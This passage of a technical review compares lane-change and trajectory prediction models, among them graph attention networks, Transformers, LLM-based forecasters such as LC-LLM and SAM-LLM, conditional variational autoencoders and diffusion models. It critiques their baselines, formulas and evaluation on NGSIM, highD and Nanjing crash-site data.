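The edge features, relative speed and distance, let the ranking of neighbours depend on which vehicle is looking to change lanes. The score is a sum of three terms, and the term from vehicle $i$ is the same for all of its neighbours, so it cannot change their order. Without the edge term, a lorry that outranked a sports car for one driver would outrank it for every driver connected to both. Dot-product attention does not have this problem because it multiplies the query by the key instead of adding them.

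Graph models also often assume that close vehicles matter most. *Dynamic Graph Neural Network for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction and Driving Intent Recognition* (Wu, Wang and Gong, 2026) multiplies each weight by $e^{-d/15}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. A car 15 m away keeps 37% of its weight, but a new follower 60 m behind keeps only 1.8%, however fast it is closing in. The July 2026 network has a milder form of this weakness because it keeps at most six vehicles per scene, chosen by distance. In dense traffic, it can therefore leave out a fast follower in favour of slower cars nearby.

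### Joint prediction of manoeuvre and path

Many lane-change Transformers predict the manoeuvre and the path together. The usual reference point is the Dual Transformer (Gao et al., 2023), which uses one Transformer to estimate the manoeuvre and another to estimate the path, with information shared between them.

Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *KnowLCP*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, start from this design and add what they call driving knowledge. For the manoeuvre, this consists of the time to collision and two measures of how long and how far it has been below 2.5 s. For the path, it consists of a trajectory calculated from the equations of vehicle motion and an estimate of how the intention to change lanes is developing. The network turns each into an extra key and value and inserts them into every attention layer:

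$$\mathbf{z}_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\mathbf{v}_j+\sum_p e^{\tilde{s}_{ip}}\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_p}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}+\sum_p e^{\tilde{s}_{ip}}}$$

Here $p$ runs over the added pieces of knowledge, which compete for weight with the vehicles' own histories.

The evaluation of KnowLCP used 10,126 samples from NGSIM and 15,432 from highD, each with 3 s of history and a 3 s prediction horizon, and 15% of the samples were kept for the final test. On lane changes, KnowLCP had a lower RMSE than the strongest baseline, the Dual Transformer, with 3.87 m versus 4.22 m on NGSIM and 1.02 m versus 1.11 m on highD. The paper's headline gains are about 10% averaged across RMSE and ADE, and 8.3 to 10.3% for manoeuvre recognition. In lane keeping, WAKE, a model that also uses vehicle motion equations, was slightly better than KnowLCP.

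The added knowledge is calculated from the same tracks the network already receives, so the gain is not due to more data. When Lu and colleagues supplied the same knowledge as ordinary input, the error on NGSIM was 4.05 m. Roughly half of the 35 cm gain therefore comes from calculating the quantities in advance, and the other half from inserting them at every layer.

The NGSIM errors are suspiciously large. In lane keeping, KnowLCP's average error over the 3 s is 3.02 m, close to what Deo and Trivedi's constant-velocity forecast reached only at the end of the third second. The samples differ, and Lu and colleagues report no constant-velocity result, so it is unclear whether their network beats one. The risk measure is also flawed because it averages the time to collision over all neighbours. With equal weights, a vehicle 2 s from contact and another 20 s away give 11 s, which hides the imminent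 collision.

### Predicting several vehicles together

A lane change affects how the new follower moves, so separate forecasts for the two vehicles can contradict each other. DSiGAT, the July 2026 network, predicts the trajectories of up to six vehicles at once. During training, it is penalised whenever two predicted positions come within 2 m of each other. The team trained and tested it on 15,466 scenes from I-80, 10,666 from US-101 and 24,292 from highD, and kept all windows from each trajectory group in the same part of the split. The table gives the RMSE in metres at 4 s.

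| Model | I-80 | US-101 | highD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.67 |
| Dual Transformer | 5.78 | 5.91 | 4.89 |
| LSTM with convolutional pooling | 3.14 | 3.27 | 2.78 |
| GRIP++ (graph network) | 2.14 | 2.23 | 1.89 |
| DSiGAT | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.33 |

DSiGAT's error at this horizon is 30 to 37% lower than that of GRIP++, although GRIP++ was 1 cm better at 2 s on highD. The Dual Transformer, the best baseline for Lu and colleagues, does worse here than assuming constant velocity, and the constant-velocity error itself looks too high. On highD it grows almost exactly in proportion to time, from 1.12 m at 1 s to 4.67 m at 4 s, as if the velocities were off by more than 1 m/s. Velocity errors that large are unlikely in drone data accurate to a few centimetres, so both baselines were probably set up poorly.

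The joint forecasts are more consistent, but far from safe to plan with. On I-80, two vehicles came within 2 m in 8.7% of DSiGAT's predicted scenes, compared with 10.9% for GRIP++. Cars are more than 4 m long, so two cars in the same lane can overlap by a metre or more without being counted.

DSiGAT also reintroduces forecasts that fall halfway between two lanes, because it calculates one path for each of three manoeuvres and outputs the average of the paths, weighted by probability. The separate paths would be more useful to a planner.

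### MTR, Wayformer and Autobot

Three general motion predictors keep their alternatives apart. MTR, Wayformer and Autobot date from 2021 and 2022 and also have to handle junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, where a list of lane-change manoeuvres would be useless. They take the recent tracks of the road users and a map of the surrounding road. MTR and Wayformer describe the map as short pieces of lane line, each a series of points. Their output is a mixture of $K$ futures:

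$$P(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\prod_{t}\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathbf{y}_t;\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{k,t},\Sigma_{k,t}\right)$$

This resembles Deo and Trivedi's mixture of six manoeuvres, except that the futures are unlabelled. If the predicted futures were all trained equally on every recording, they would move towards the same average path, so each model needs a way to keep them different.

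MTR (Motion Transformer) predicts several alternative paths, each tied to a destination chosen in advance. Before training, a clustering algorithm sorts the endpoints of recorded paths into 64 groups, whose centres become "intention points". Each point supplies one query, which the decoder turns into a predicted path. For each recording, training corrects only the predicted path whose intention point is closest to the true endpoint, and raises that path's probability. Each decoder layer also refines the path predicted so far, using the parts of the map near it. *LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarises the design as "global intention localization and local movement refinement".

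Wayformer, from Waymo, predicts possible futures from learned queries instead of fixed destinations. For each training recording, only the predicted future closest to the true path is corrected. The paper focuses on the input and shows that a single attention encoder for tracks, map pieces and traffic lights does as well as more complicated designs with a separate encoder for each. To save time, the encoder can condense these items into a smaller set before the later layers.

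Autobot alternates attention over time with attention over vehicles and learns a separate set of initial values for each predicted future. During training, it divides the weight of each recording among the futures according to how well they explain it, instead of assigning it all to the closest one. In the joint version, each future covers the whole scene. In one future, a car can move left while its new follower brakes, and in another, the car can wait while the follower passes. This is the most useful of the three outputs for gap acceptance, because each vehicle's path makes sense only with the other's.

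None of these methods guarantees that the predicted futures include a lane change. Over 8 s, a car at 30 m/s travels 160 m farther than one at 10 m/s, while the next lane is 3.5 m away. Clustering by endpoint will therefore tend to separate futures by speed before it separates them by lane. MTR then cuts its 64 futures to six, dropping those that end close to a more probable one. On a motorway, all six could stay in the same lane at different speeds, leaving an unlikely cut-in out of the forecast the planner receives. Driving tests of the three models have to be considered separately, because a planner does not use all parts of a forecast equally.

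### Gains from the network, the data and the map

Most papers change the network and its inputs together, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Wu and colleagues provide one of the more useful comparisons. They trained on balanced samples from NGSIM and highD, with 3 s of motion before the lane change and 4 s after it. The RMSE below is averaged over the horizons.

| Model | RMSE |
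|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.31 m |
| Transformer | 2.08 m |
| LSTM with predicted manoeuvre | 1.82 m |
| DGInet (dynamic graph network) | 1.45 m |
| Transformer with graph attention and predicted manoeuvre | 1.35 m |

Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer reduces the error by 0.23 m. Keeping the LSTM and adding the predicted manoeuvre as an input reduces it by 0.49 m, more than twice as much. The model in the last row adds both the manoeuvre and graph attention, so their separate effects are unknown.

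The predicted manoeuvre probably improves the forecast less on the road. Wu and colleagues smooth each track with a centred window of 11 frames, so on NGSIM the last observed position includes up to half a second of future data. Their network also passes on only the most probable manoeuvre. If a car has a 51% chance of staying in lane and a 49% chance of moving over, the forecast treats staying in lane as certain.

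Other researchers try to improve predictions by using more data. *TrajPT* (2025) first trains a Transformer on pNEUMA, a large collection of drone recordings from Athens, and then adapts it to predict lane changes and trajectories. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving With Transferred Trajectory Interaction*, predict the manoeuvre using the representation of surrounding traffic from models already trained to predict trajectories. This handles any number of neighbouring vehicles, whereas many earlier models need a fixed number and fill empty positions with invented vehicles. Both papers report better results than their baselines. Measuring how much of such a gain comes from the additional recordings requires a comparison with the same network without the earlier training.

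Map input can matter more than the choice of network. Yu and colleagues removed nearly all of their LSTM's sideways error on simulated city streets by switching to positions along the lane's centreline, a far larger improvement than any change of architecture covered here achieved. Maps help much less on a straight motorway, where a car's own track already shows where the road goes, than at bends, slip roads and lane closures. Detailed maps are expensive to collect and go out of date, for example at roadworks, where drivers often have to change lanes.

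### Lane changes written as text

A language model predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the text before it. Peng and colleagues framed lane-change prediction as this task in LC-LLM, which uses the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The prompt gives the number of lanes, the target vehicle's lane, type and speed, and its positions over the past 2 s. It also gives the type, speed and distance of the nearest vehicle within 200 m in each of eight directions. LC-LLM outputs a few reasons, the predicted manoeuvre and the target vehicle's position at each of the next four seconds.

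Training adjusts a small set of added weights so that the correct tokens become more probable. The loss does not measure distance, so if the correct position is 103.26 m, predicting 93.26 m (a 10 m error) does not necessarily give a higher loss than predicting 103.29 m (a 3 cm error).

The team trained on 144,000 samples from the first 50 highD recordings and tested on 24,000 from the last ten, with equal numbers of left changes, right changes and lane keeping. At 4 s, the lateral RMSE was 0.21 m and the longitudinal RMSE was 0.66 m, 64% and 66% below the baselines, an LSTM and a Transformer that the team had rebuilt. Without this training, the same Llama model was off by 63 m longitudinally, so its general knowledge of driving could not replace training on the recordings.

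Reasoning about traffic explains little of LC-LLM's improvement over the baselines. With only the target vehicle's own data and no written reasoning, its errors work out at about 0.24 m laterally and 0.93 m longitudinally, compared with about 0.59 m and 1.93 m for the baselines. This version therefore achieved more than nine tenths of the full model's lateral gain and almost four fifths of its longitudinal gain. Most of the improvement came either from a very large network extrapolating tracks better or from weak baselines.

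### Four numbers instead of a list of points

Writing coordinates token by token is slow, so Cao, Shi and Xu (2025), in *SAM-LLM*, have the model write the parameters of a curve instead. Traffic researchers describe a complete lane change of width $W$ and duration $D$ by

$$y(t)=\frac{Wt}{D}-\frac{W}{2\pi}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{D}\right)$$

which starts and ends with no sideways speed. SAM-LLM makes its forecast when the vehicle crosses the line, so it needs only the second half of the manoeuvre. It writes $W$, $D$, the sideways speed $v_0$ at the crossing and the change in forward speed $\Delta v_x$, and the paper gives the path as

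$$y(t)=v_0t+\frac{W-2v_0D}{\pi}\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2D}\right),\qquad v_x(t)=v_{x,0}+\frac{\Delta v_x\,t}{D}$$

For lane keeping, the model still writes four points.

Cao and colleagues describe the parameters as physically meaningful, but the printed formula does not fit their description. Its derivative gives a sideways speed of $W/2D$ at the crossing and $v_0$ at the end, so a car with $W=3.5$ m, $D=4$ s and $v_0=0.7$ m/s would start at 0.44 m/s and still be moving sideways at 0.7 m/s when it should have settled in its lane. The formula may be misprinted, since the measured sideways errors are small.

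SAM-LLM was compared with two versions of LC-LLM on 2,766 highD samples, with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 used for all three. At 4 s, SAM-LLM's curve reduced the sideways error in lane changes by 2 to 3 cm compared with the four-point version of LC-LLM, but the error along the road rose from 2.34 to 2.63 m for left changes and from 1.80 to 2.46 m for right changes. The curve uses a single number for the change in speed, which cannot describe a driver who brakes for the new leader and then accelerates. Giving up accuracy along the road for a smaller sideways error is a poor trade for planning, because the gap to the new leader or follower is measured along the road, and the lane the car is entering is already clear by the time of the crossing.

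The curve saves time, but not enough. The table shows how long each forecast takes and how far a car travels in that time at 30 m/s. The first three rows come from Wu and colleagues and the last three from Cao and colleagues. The teams used different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Model | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5 ms | 0.1 m |
| Transformer | 11 ms | 0.3 m |
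| Transformer with graph attention and manoeuvre | 18 ms | 0.5 m |
| DSiGAT, up to six vehicles | 168 ms | 5 m |
| SAM-LLM | 747 ms | 22 m |
| LC-LLM, 4 points | 916 ms | 27 m |
| LC-LLM, 20 points | 1,628 ms | 49 m |

A forecast that takes 0.7 s is too slow for an automated vehicle that needs several a second for every neighbouring vehicle. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and smaller models and faster chips will reduce this time, but the language model would have to run about 40 times faster to match Wu and colleagues' slowest network.

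### Attention weights and written reasons as explanations

Researchers often plot attention weights to show which vehicles a forecast depended on. Lu and colleagues found that adding knowledge to KnowLCP shifted weight towards surrounding vehicles when the model predicted the manoeuvre, and towards the target's own track when it predicted the path. They take this as a sign that the model resembles a human driver. *Enhancing Interaction Modeling with Agent Selection and Physical Coefficient for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) argues that neither attention nor graph networks reveal the logic behind a decision.

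The mathematics supports the sceptics. Removing vehicle $j$ from a single attention calculation, and letting the other weights grow to fill its share, changes the output by

$$\Delta\mathbf{z}_i=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\left(\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{v}_j\right)$$

The effect of removing a vehicle depends on its weight and on how far its value is from the average. In the earlier example, removing the new follower raises the output from −0.32 to +1.74, so its 75% weight was a fair guide. If its value had equalled the average of the other two, removing it would have changed nothing, even with the same 75% weight. Liu and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each weight by the size of the value before drawing it. In later layers, the weights are also misleading because each vehicle's numbers already contain information from the others. KnowLCP's weights come from the last layer,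 where a high weight on the target may reflect the influence of the car behind it.

LC-LLM's written reasons are easier to read but have a similar problem. highD does not record why drivers changed lanes, and a program generated the reasons in LC-LLM's training examples by rule. It described a sideways speed above 1.5 km/h as "significant lateral movement" and a lane with a slower vehicle ahead as "blocked". It also used the direction the vehicle actually went, labelling a left change behind a slower vehicle as overtaking.

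Peng and colleagues checked LC-LLM's reasons by hand on 100 test samples and scored them at 97.2 out of 100. The score measures how well the reasons agree with the rules, so it shows that the model can reproduce the rules, not that its forecast depends on them. The model writes its reasons before its forecast, so they can influence it, and adding them improved the predicted paths.

A better test for both kinds of explanation is to change the input and run the model again. If a forecast supposedly depends on the new follower, moving that vehicle 50 m back should change the forecast. For a language model, a researcher can also edit the written reason from "left front is free" to "left front is blocked" and check whether the predicted path stays in its lane. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report such a test. It needs no new recordings, and it measures how much the forecast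 would change if one vehicle's track were wrong, which a planner has to know.

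## Variational models that generate many possible trajectories

The same three seconds of motion can come before several different lane changes. Deo and Trivedi's six manoeuvres cover some of the differences, but not whether the vehicle pulls out ahead of or behind the next car in the target lane. Variational models learn such alternatives from the recordings, without manoeuvre labels.

Which of two vehicles goes first can matter more than the manoeuvre itself. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017) studied two cars that must swap lanes over a short distance, as at a motorway ramp. Either car could go first. If the cars start level, a forecast that averages the two possible orders keeps them level, so that neither can change lanes.

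### A latent variable and three networks

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) adds a latent variable $z$, which is not recorded in the data, to the history $\mathbf{X}$ and the future $\mathbf{Y}$. The variable $z$ is a category or a short list of numbers that represents whatever the history leaves open, such as which car goes first. *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that the usual training loss doesn't tie any part of $z$ to a particular meaning, so researchers have to interpret its values after training.

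The model has three networks. The prior $p(z\mid\mathbf{X})$ estimates from the history how probable each value of $z$ is. The decoder $p(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X},z)$ predicts the trajectory for a given $z$. The recognition network $q(z\mid\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y})$ works only during training, when it also receives the true future and estimates which $z$ fits it. Together, the prior and the decoder give

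$$p(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X})=\sum_z p(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X},z)\,p(z\mid\mathbf{X})$$

which is Deo and Trivedi's mixture with $z$ in place of the manoeuvre.

Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, allow $z$ 25 possible values and find that only a few have much probability at any moment. Like the LSTM model CiT, their model can take the automated vehicle's planned actions as an input. They warn that a model trained on recordings may confuse correlation with causation. For example, if drivers in the recordings speed up mainly when they see the other car yielding, the model may predict that speeding up makes the other car yield.

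### The lower bound

Training should raise the probability that the model gives to the recorded futures. With 25 values of $z$ a computer can add up the sum exactly. If $z$ is a list of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no formula. Estimating it with random values from the prior is wasteful, because most of them make the recorded future nearly impossible. The recognition network proposes better values, and dividing by $q$ corrects for having chosen them:

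$$p(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X})=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y})}\!\left[\frac{p(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X},z)\,p(z\mid\mathbf{X})}{q(z\mid\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y})}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over values drawn from $q$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X},z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y})\,\Vert\,p(z\mid\mathbf{X})\big)$$

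Training maximises the right-hand side, called the evidence lower bound. Its first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can reproduce the recorded future from the proposed $z$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when the recognition network's distribution matches the prior and grows as the two distributions diverge. Without this term, the recognition network could encode the whole recorded future in $z$ for the decoder to reproduce. The model would then fail on the road, where the future is not available as an input.

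Suppose $z$ has two values, "stay" with a prior probability of 80% and "move" with 20%, and the recorded car moved. The decoder gives the recorded path a density of 0.01 under "stay" and 0.5 under "move". The true log-probability is $\log(0.8\times0.01+0.2\times0.5)=-2.23$. The table shows the bound for three possible outputs of the recognition network.

| Probability given to "move" | Reconstruction | KL | Lower bound |
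|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the prior | −3.82 | 0 | −3.82 |
| 90% | −1.08 | 1.15 | −2.23 |
| 100% | −0.69 | 1.61 | −2.30 |

The bound equals the true value at 93%, the correct probability of "move" given the path. Raising the bound therefore trains the recognition network to infer $z$ correctly and the other two networks to predict.

### Training through a random draw

When $z$ is continuous, the recognition network usually outputs a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and a spread $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$, and the program draws $z$ from the corresponding bell curve. This draw interrupts training, because the program cannot calculate how a small change in $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ would alter a number that came from a random generator. The remedy, known as the reparameterisation trick, is to draw the randomness separately:

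$$\mathbf{z}=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\boldsymbol{\sigma}\odot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},\qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\mathbf{I})$$

For a fixed $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, $\mathbf{z}$ now changes smoothly with $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$. Many models also replace the prior network with a standard bell curve, of mean 0 and spread 1, for which

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

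An entry of $\mathbf{z}$ with mean 1 and spread 0.5 costs 0.82 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

On the road, the program draws several values of $z$ from the prior, and the decoder turns each into a complete trajectory. A few draws can miss a rare manoeuvre. If a cut-in has a probability of 5%, 20 draws contain no cut-in 36% of the time. Janjoš, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Unscented Autoencoders for Trajectory Prediction*, call random sampling potentially dangerous and choose the values of $z$ by a fixed rule instead.

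### When the model ignores the latent variable

A CVAE can reach a fairly good bound without using $z$. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the recognition network returns the prior whatever the future was, the KL term falls to zero, and the decoder predicts from the history alone. Every draw of $z$ then produces almost the same trajectory, although the model still appears to generate many. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) treats the collapse as a local optimum in training.

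Conditional models are especially prone to ignoring the latent variable $z$. *Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (2020) found that when the history is informative, a powerful decoder can reconstruct the data equally well without $z$. Motorway driving makes the problem worse, because continuing straight ahead is usually the correct prediction. In *Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders for Structured Sequence Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2019), only about 10% of the highD trajectories contained a lane change or an interaction. The table gives errors in metres; those for the CVAEs are averages over the closest tenth of the samples.

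| Model | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.09 | 2.66 |
| Simple network with one path | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| CVAE | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| CVAE, KL weight raised in cycles | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| CVAE with flexible prior | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| The same, history withheld from the decoder | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The ordinary CVAE had the same ADE as a network that predicts a single path, even though only its closest samples were scored, so its samples can hardly have differed. Raising the KL weight from zero in repeated cycles, which gives the model time to start using $z$, improved the score but did not prevent the collapse. For a car that changed lanes, all five plotted samples still continued in the original lane. Withholding the history from the decoder worked better, because the decoder then has to get all its information from $z$. This requires a prior that depends on the history.

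Posterior collapse begins when the variance that the decoder assumes exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction, according to *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For example, if a model describes only a car's final sideways position and 10% of cars end up 3.5 m to one side, the variance is $0.1\times0.9\times3.5^2=1.1$ m², so collapse begins once the decoder assumes a standard deviation above 1.05 m. Adding the KL term with weight $\beta$ to a squared error has the same effect as assuming a variance of $\beta/2$, so a weight above 2.2 would make this model ignore lane changes.

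Collapse can go unnoticed when only accuracy is measured. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, tested for it directly in a model that controlled a robot arm. The test kept the trained decoder fixed and compared its error when it received the recognition network's $z$ with its error when it received zero. At every nonzero KL weight tested on the original tasks, $z$ reduced the error very little. At the default weight of 10, each nat of information in $z$ added 10 to the loss, far more than the total reconstruction error of about 0.09. An earlier paper had reported that removing the recognition network cut the arm's success rate from 35% to 2%. Over ten pairs of training runs on the original images, Kang measured a drop of 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 13.6-point drop to a 7-point rise.

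A variational model can also ignore the neighbouring vehicles, which *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling* (2021) calls social posterior collapse. During training, the recognition network receives the true path, which already reflects the neighbours' influence. The decoder can therefore reconstruct a car braking for a new leader without learning that new leaders make cars brake. On the road, the true path is unavailable, and the model has not learned to predict it from the neighbours. Adjusting the KL weight does not address this, because the model already uses $z$.

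### Which models give a density

A planner needs the probability that another car will be in the gap, which it can compute by integrating a probability density over the gap. If the model provides only samples, the planner has to estimate this probability by counting how many trajectories enter the gap, and 20 samples give an estimate only in steps of 5%.

| Family | Output | Density |
|---|---|---|
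| Gaussian mixture | Means, spreads and weights | Explicit |
| CVAE, discrete $z$ | Mixture or samples | Exact sum over $z$ |
| CVAE, continuous $z$ | Samples | Lower bound or estimate |
| Normalising flow | Samples | Exact |
| Adversarial network | Samples | None |
| Diffusion model | Samples | Only with much extra computation |

A Gaussian mixture is the simplest choice, but the researcher has to fix the number of components, and each has the same bell shape. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) uses a CVAE with 25 discrete values of $z$, so the density remains an explicit sum. A normalising flow transforms a simple bell curve into a complicated distribution through reversible steps. Each step stretches or squeezes space by a known factor, so the density can be calculated exactly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use such a flow as their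 flexible prior, which gives the exact density of $z$ but not of the trajectory.

A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce trajectories that a second network cannot distinguish from recorded ones. The generator can achieve this by producing only the common manoeuvres, a failure called mode collapse. A CVAE is partly protected because the lower bound used to train it includes every recording, even the rare ones, but the highD results show that it can lose rare manoeuvres too. To compare the two methods on pedestrians, Ivanovic and colleagues had to fit a smooth density to each model's samples. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was −1.14 for Trajectron++, a CVAE, and 5.80 for Social GAN, an adversarial network. The models also differ in other ways, so the generative method may not explain the whole gap.

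Diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into a trajectory in many small steps. In training, the program mixes a recorded trajectory $\mathbf{x}_0$ with noise,

$$\mathbf{x}_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\mathbf{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $k$ grows, and the network learns to estimate the noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) describes such a network as learning the gradient of the log-density, the direction in which a trajectory would become more probable. This is enough to draw samples but does not give the density itself. Flow matching, which *TrajFlow* (2025) uses for motion prediction, learns a velocity that carries noise to a trajectory along a straight line.

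Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, cut the number of sampling steps from 1,000 to 10, which makes it practical to draw several samples per forecast. They draw nine and sort them into at most three groups by fitting a Gaussian mixture. Nine samples are too few for this, because a three-component mixture has 17 adjustable parameters and the samples supply only 18 numbers. The team chose nine so that the average path would be accurate to about 2.8 m, but this does not ensure that the samples include rare manoeuvres. A cut-in with a probability of 5% would be absent from all nine samples 63% of the time.

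On highD, the average of the nine paths had an ADE of 1.37 m over 5 s. Choosing the closest of the three groups in hindsight lowered this by only 4 cm, to 1.33 m. GFTNNv2, which predicts a single path, had an ADE of 0.72 m. The diffusion network probably does so much worse because it receives the traffic scene only as one of at most 256 categories, without the neighbours' positions. Scenes in the same category can have gaps of quite different lengths.

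*SocialTraj* (2025) gives its diffusion model additional inputs, including the automated vehicle's plan and an estimate of how considerate the other driver is. The estimate is an angle $\alpha$ that weights the driver's own interests by $\cos\alpha$ and those of others by $\sin\alpha$. In one merge on I-80, a driver moving at about 7 m/s lets a faster car in and receives an angle of about 135°. Taken literally, this means that the driver wants to be worse off, since $\cos 135°$ is negative. But the driver may have let the car in only because slow, dense traffic left no chance to close the gap.

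### Lane changes after crashes

Chen and colleagues take a more direct approach and predict whether the new follower will yield. They recorded a merging section in Nanjing by drone from 7:30 to 9:30 on working days for a year. The drones hovered at 300 m and covered about 400 m of road. More than 200 hours of usable video contained 50 crashes, after which 1,374 vehicles changed lanes to get past. The team compared these lane changes with an equal number of ordinary ones at the same site.

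| | After a crash | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one new follower did not yield | 79.4% | 28.6% | 21.7% |
| Time spent facing such followers, where there were any | Nearly 50% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Mean duration | 18.5 s | 12.4 s | 10.9 s |
| Mean speed at the start | 1.33 m/s | 4.65 m/s | 3.56 m/s |
| Time to collision below 2 s | 41% | 16% | 9% |
| Time to collision below 1 s | 16% | 6% | 4% |

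In this setting, new followers keep closing the gap, which can interrupt a lane change after it has begun. Most prediction models assume that the lane change will continue without interruption.

A new follower counts as not yielding if it speeds up or moves forward so that the gap closes, so the 79.4% figure does not measure how many drivers were refusing to help. The crash had brought the lane changers almost to a stop while traffic in the target lane moved much faster, so some followers would have passed before the lane changer could move over, whatever their drivers intended. The reason matters little for a path forecast, because the gap closes either way.

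### The yielding predictor and the decoder

The model receives one second of motion for five vehicles: the lane changer, the crashed vehicle, the new leader, the new follower and the vehicle behind the new follower. The variational part summarizes this history with a recurrent network, calculates a mean and a spread, and draws 20 values of $z$.

The yielding predictor treats the vehicles as a graph and computes attention weights between them from their relative speeds and accelerations and the distances between them. It averages the results into one description of the scene for each observed time step, then uses these descriptions to estimate the probability that the new follower will be yielding at each future time step. A Transformer decoder produces the path from the history, $z$ and the predicted yielding. The training loss is a weighted sum of the squared position error, the KL divergence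 and the error in the yielding forecast.

Chen and colleagues assign the yielding labels in hindsight. They label every follower as not yielding until the gap that the lane changer finally uses appears, and as yielding from then on. If a hesitant driver passes up a good gap, the follower behind it still counts as not yielding. The predictor therefore partly learns when the lane changer will merge, which helps forecast the path but is not quite the same as predicting the follower's behaviour.

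The printed equations also conflict with the text, which describes a recognition network that takes the future trajectory as input. The equations calculate $z$ from the history alone. Random numbers drawn that way carry no information about what the driver did next. With a squared-error loss they could only add to the error, so training should make the decoder ignore them. Yet without the yielding predictor, the plotted samples scatter widely. The actual program probably uses the future trajectory during training, and the equations omit it.

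### What each part contributes

The table gives errors in metres at a 5 s horizon.

| Model | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Variational part alone | 0.860 | 2.384 |
| Transformer alone | 0.892 | 2.238 |
| Both | 0.842 | 2.149 |
| Both, with yielding | 0.713 | 1.897 |
| 2018 LSTM with convolutional pooling | 0.803 | 2.204 |
| Social GAN | 0.893 | 2.304 |

Adding the variational part to the Transformer lowers the ADE by 5 cm, and adding yielding lowers it by another 13 cm. Without yielding, the combined model has a higher ADE than the 2018 LSTM. The 5 cm may be chance, because each variant has only one published figure and Kang's repeated runs show how much such comparisons can change between training runs. The 13 cm is more convincing because the improvement is at least 10% at every horizon from 1 to 5 s.

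The team did not test the Transformer with yielding but without the variational part, so the results do not show that the best model needs $z$. They also did not test the model with the graph network but without the yielding labels. The graph network supplies relative speeds and distances in a convenient form, which may account for some of the 13 cm.

The errors are small mainly because the cars are slow. At 1.33 m/s, a car travels 6.7 m in five seconds, so a final error of 1.90 m is 28% of that distance. On highD, cars travel about 180 m in the same time, so the final error of 3.84 m that Neumeier and colleagues report is only 2%. The 2018 LSTM has an ADE of 2.88 m in their comparison and 0.80 m in Nanjing, but the lower error is not evidence that it predicts motion better in crash scenes than in free-flowing traffic. Chen and colleagues do not include a constant-velocity forecast, which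 would have shown how much of the low error comes from low speed.

Every case in the data also ends in a completed lane change, and the model is given the identity of the lane-changing vehicle from the start, so it predicts when and where the car moves over but not whether it will. If the automated vehicle is the new follower, the model is forecasting that vehicle's own decision about whether to yield, which its planner should supply instead.

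### Transfer to two other sites

The team applied the trained model, without further training, to 325 post-crash lane changes on another Nanjing expressway and 117 at a merging section in Chongqing. The table shows the average displacement error (ADE) at 5 s.

| Site | With yielding | 2018 LSTM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 0.713 m | 0.803 m | 11% |
| Second Nanjing site | 0.761 m | 0.917 m | 17% |
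| Chongqing | 0.784 m | 0.970 m | 19% |

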